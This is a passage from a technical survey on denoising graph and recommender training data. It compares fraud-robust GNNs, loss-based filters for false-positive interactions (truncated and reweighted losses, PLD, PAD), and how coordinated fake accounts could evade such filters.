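| RS-GNN | 81.8% | 76.3% | 5.5 | 81.6% | 74.2% | 7.4 |
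| SLAPS | 79.3% | 74.6% | 4.7 | 81.4% | 75.8% | 5.6 |

*Node classification accuracy over three runs, from In and colleagues. SLAPS builds its own graph from the node features.*

SG-GSR's lead over SuperGAT shrinks under fraud, from 2.3 to 1.5 points on Garden and from 2.1 to 1.3 on Pet. SG-GSR is ahead because it was already the better classifier on the clean graphs. If training on a cleaner sub-graph had helped it down-weight the fraudsters' edges more effectively, its lead should have grown, as it did on Cora, where SuperGAT lost 22.8 points under Metattack and SG-GSR lost only 2.4. ElasticGNN, which changes the message-passing rule and has no link predictor, comes within 0.6 points of SG-GSR on both Garden and Pet.

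Part of this result may be due to the fraudsters' edges joining random pairs of products. Random false edges do not change an ideal link predictor's ranking, so SuperGAT may have needed little protection. The fake text also matters. SLAPS, which ignores the observed edges, lost at most 0.6 points under Metattack on the graphs with features, but 4.7 and 5.6 points under fraud. Most of that loss must come from the features that the fake text corrupted, which reweighting edges cannot repair.

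SG-GSR's structural test could even favour the edges that fraudsters create. If an edge joined every pair of products that a fraudster reviewed, those products would form a tightly connected group, and node2vec would give them similar vectors.

In a simulation like this, the experimenter knows exactly which reviews are fake but has to invent the fraudsters' behaviour. Real fraudsters usually want to promote or damage particular products, which would concentrate the false edges on those products. Honest customers can also create false edges. In their 2025 work on DA-GNN, In and colleagues describe fake reviews that lead other users to engage with irrelevant items.

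### Recommendation data with ratings and reading times

A recommender predicts which items a user will like. Its training data form a graph of users and items, with an edge for each click or purchase, so its task is link prediction. A false positive is an interaction with an item that the user disliked, which later behaviour sometimes reveals. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, used three datasets with such evidence. In Adressa, a set of clicks on news articles, they counted a click as false if the user spent less than ten seconds on the article. In Amazon-book and Yelp, they counted interactions as false if the user rated the item below 3 out of 5.

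To measure the harm, they trained a recommender called NeuMF once on all interactions and once without the false positives, and tested both versions on true positives only. NeuMF learns a vector for each user and item and combines the two in a small neural network. It passes no messages along edges, so a false interaction can harm it only as a training target. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of target noise better than the experiments on poisoned citation graphs do.

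*Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) measures recall at 20, the share of a user's held-out items that the model ranks among its top 20. In the revised figures, including the false positives lowered recall from 40.4% to 31.6% on Adressa and from 2.93% to 2.65% on Amazon-book. The share of false positives was 59% on Adressa and only 7% on Amazon-book, so even a small share lowered recall somewhat.

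These interactions come from real people, but the labels are only approximate. A reader can get what they wanted from a short news item in eight seconds, and a low rating can reflect a late delivery. A customer who rates a detective novel at 2 may still like detective novels, in which case the edge still helps predict what they will read next.

### High loss early in training

Wang and colleagues tracked the training loss on true and false positives while NeuMF trained on all of Adressa. The false positives had a clearly higher loss during roughly the first 1,000 training steps. By the end, the two groups had similar losses because the model had memorised both. The other recommenders and datasets showed the same pattern.

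Their explanation is that users dislike these items, so the interactions resemble the unobserved pairs used as negatives. This agrees with the formula for the best score, $\log(p/q)$. An observed edge has a high loss when its score is low, so detecting false positives by their loss means using the link predictor's own scores, taken before it has memorised individual edges.

### Discarding or down-weighting high-loss interactions

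Wang and colleagues turned this into two training methods. The truncated loss ignores an observed interaction between user $u$ and item $i$ if its cross-entropy loss is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trunc}}(u,i)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mathcal{L}_{CE}(u,i)>\tau \text{ and the interaction is observed}\\ \mathcal{L}_{CE}(u,i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Losses fall during training, so a drop rate sets the threshold at each step $T$. The rate is $\min(\alpha T,\epsilon_{\max})$, which rises steadily from zero to $\epsilon_{\max}$. In the reported tests, the best $\epsilon_{\max}$ was between 0.1 and 0.3, and performance fell sharply above 0.4.

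The reweighted loss keeps every interaction but multiplies its loss by a power of the predicted probability $\hat y_{ui}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}}(u,i)=\hat y_{ui}^{\,\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(u,i)$$

Negative examples get the weight $(1-\hat y_{ui})^\beta$ instead. The best values of $\beta$ were between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.2, a positive example with a predicted probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.63, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.98. Without weights, the less likely example pulls its user and item together nine times as hard as the other. Weighting reduces this to 5.8 times.

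Wang and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they compute gradients. Setting the gradient to zero for a predictor with unlimited data and capacity then gives

$$s^*(x)=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\qquad(\beta<1)$$

With $\beta=0.2$, every score is 25% larger than without the weights, and the order of the pairs does not change. This kind of reweighting therefore cannot restore an order that false positives have reversed. Any gain in ranking must come from the limits of real training, such as slower memorisation of the false positives.

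| Dataset | False share | Measure | Ordinary loss | Truncated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | 59% | Recall at 20 | 31.59% | 31.06% | 31.85% |
| Amazon-book | 7% | Recall at 50 | 5.12% | 7.25% | 6.28% |
| Yelp | 16% | Recall at 50 | 7.50% | 8.25% | 7.88% |

*Results for NeuMF, from Wang and colleagues' 2021 version.*

Averaged over all datasets and measures, the truncated loss gave relative improvements of 15.6% for NeuMF, 7.1% for GMF, a simpler model, and 5.4% for CDAE, which already trains with random noise. The reweighted loss gave smaller improvements of 8.8%, 4.3% and 2.5%, respectively.

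Almost none of the gain came from Adressa. The 2020 version reported that NeuMF's recall at 3 on Adressa rose from 10.9% to 14.2%, but in the revised results the ordinary loss also reached 14.2%. Adressa violates Wang and colleagues' assumption that false positives are a minority.

The truncated loss is also imprecise. With GMF on Amazon-book, it discarded nearly half of the false positives, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were false, which implies that it discarded about a third of all purchases. Wang and colleagues report that its precision was about twice that of random discarding. However, 7% of the purchases in this dataset are false, so discarding purchases at random would have a precision of about 7%. Their random baseline may be lower because it also counts the sampled negatives. Since about 90% of the discarded purchases were genuine, some of the gain could come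 from training on easier examples. Discarding the same number of high-loss purchases known to be genuine would test this.

### Genuine interactions with a high loss

More recent work examines which genuine interactions such methods mistake for false ones. *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System* (2025) found that the losses of normal and noisy interactions overlap substantially at every noise level it tested, mainly because users differ. Suppose a user with conventional taste has losses of 0.2 on genuine interactions and 0.6 on false ones, while a user with unusual taste has losses of 0.8 and 1.5. A single threshold of 0.7 would discard all of the second user's interactions and keep the first user's false ones. The paper's method, PLD, therefore resamples interactions according to each user's own loss distribution.

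SuperGAT's softmax also compares edges within one node's neighbourhood, but its link prediction loss trains all edges towards the same target.

Loss can also depend on an item's popularity. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, trained GMF on Yelp and found that, early in training, genuine interactions with unpopular items had losses at least as high as those of noisy interactions. The model has seen few examples of these items and has not yet learned good vectors for them. Zeng and colleagues prove that if losses on unpopular items tend to be higher, any weight that falls as the loss rises shifts training further towards popular items. They present the Yelp result as an illustration and do not claim that it holds for every model or dataset.

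Their remedy, PAD, reduces the effect of a denoising weight $w$ on unpopular items:

$$w_{\text{PAD}}(u,i)=(1-s_i)+s_i\,w(u,i),\qquad s_i=\Big(\frac{\text{pop}(i)}{\max_j \text{pop}(j)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

Here $\text{pop}(i)$ is the number of interactions with item $i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.3, the most popular item keeps the weight of 0.3, while an item with 1% of its popularity gets 0.93.

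Zeng and colleagues tested PAD on three datasets and found that it generally outperformed earlier denoising methods, especially with models based on matrix factorisation, such as GMF and NeuMF. But LightGCN, a recommender that passes messages over the user–item graph, was still competitive in several settings without denoising. Zeng and colleagues suggest that message passing already smooths the sparse signals of unpopular items. If so, a GNN may gain less from PAD than NeuMF did.

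RT-GNN uses a high loss to find wrong node labels, and In et al. raise a similar objection to it because nodes with noisy features or edges also have high losses. DA-GNN judges edges in much the same way, but it averages the early link probabilities over several rounds to make them less erratic.

### False edges that look ordinary

The recommendation studies examine the mistakes of ordinary users, which are scattered over many items. The earlier two-class graph shows how a loss-based filter would perform if an attacker instead concentrated 1,000 false edges between two subfields. If all scores start at zero and the predictor can adjust each group separately, the first training step changes a group's score in proportion to $p-q$.

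| Group of observed edges | Number | $p-q$ | Loss at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two subfields | 1,080 (1,000 false) | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Within a class | 3,200 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Other cross-class edges | 720 | −0.31 | 1.42 |

The attacker's edges have the lowest loss from the first step on. A filter that discarded the 20% of edges with the highest loss would remove 1,000 genuine edges and none of the attacker's.

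Fake accounts could do the same in a recommender. Suppose 50 accounts all click on the same 20 popular items and on one obscure product the attacker wants to promote. The model learns each account's vector only from these clicks, so nothing in the account's history conflicts with the false edge. PLD compares an account's interactions with one another, but none of a fake account's interactions reflects a real preference. PAD would also offer little protection at first, since it gives edges to unpopular items a weight close to 1.

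An experimenter could test this by adding such accounts to Amazon-book, where the ratings also identify ordinary mistakes, and comparing how many fake interactions and how many mistakes the filters remove. In their 2021 version, Wang and colleagues train first on a small set of interactions that ratings confirm as genuine, and only then apply the truncated or reweighted loss. They found that this improved recommendations with ordinary noise, and it might also help against fake accounts, provided the attacker cannot supply the ratings.
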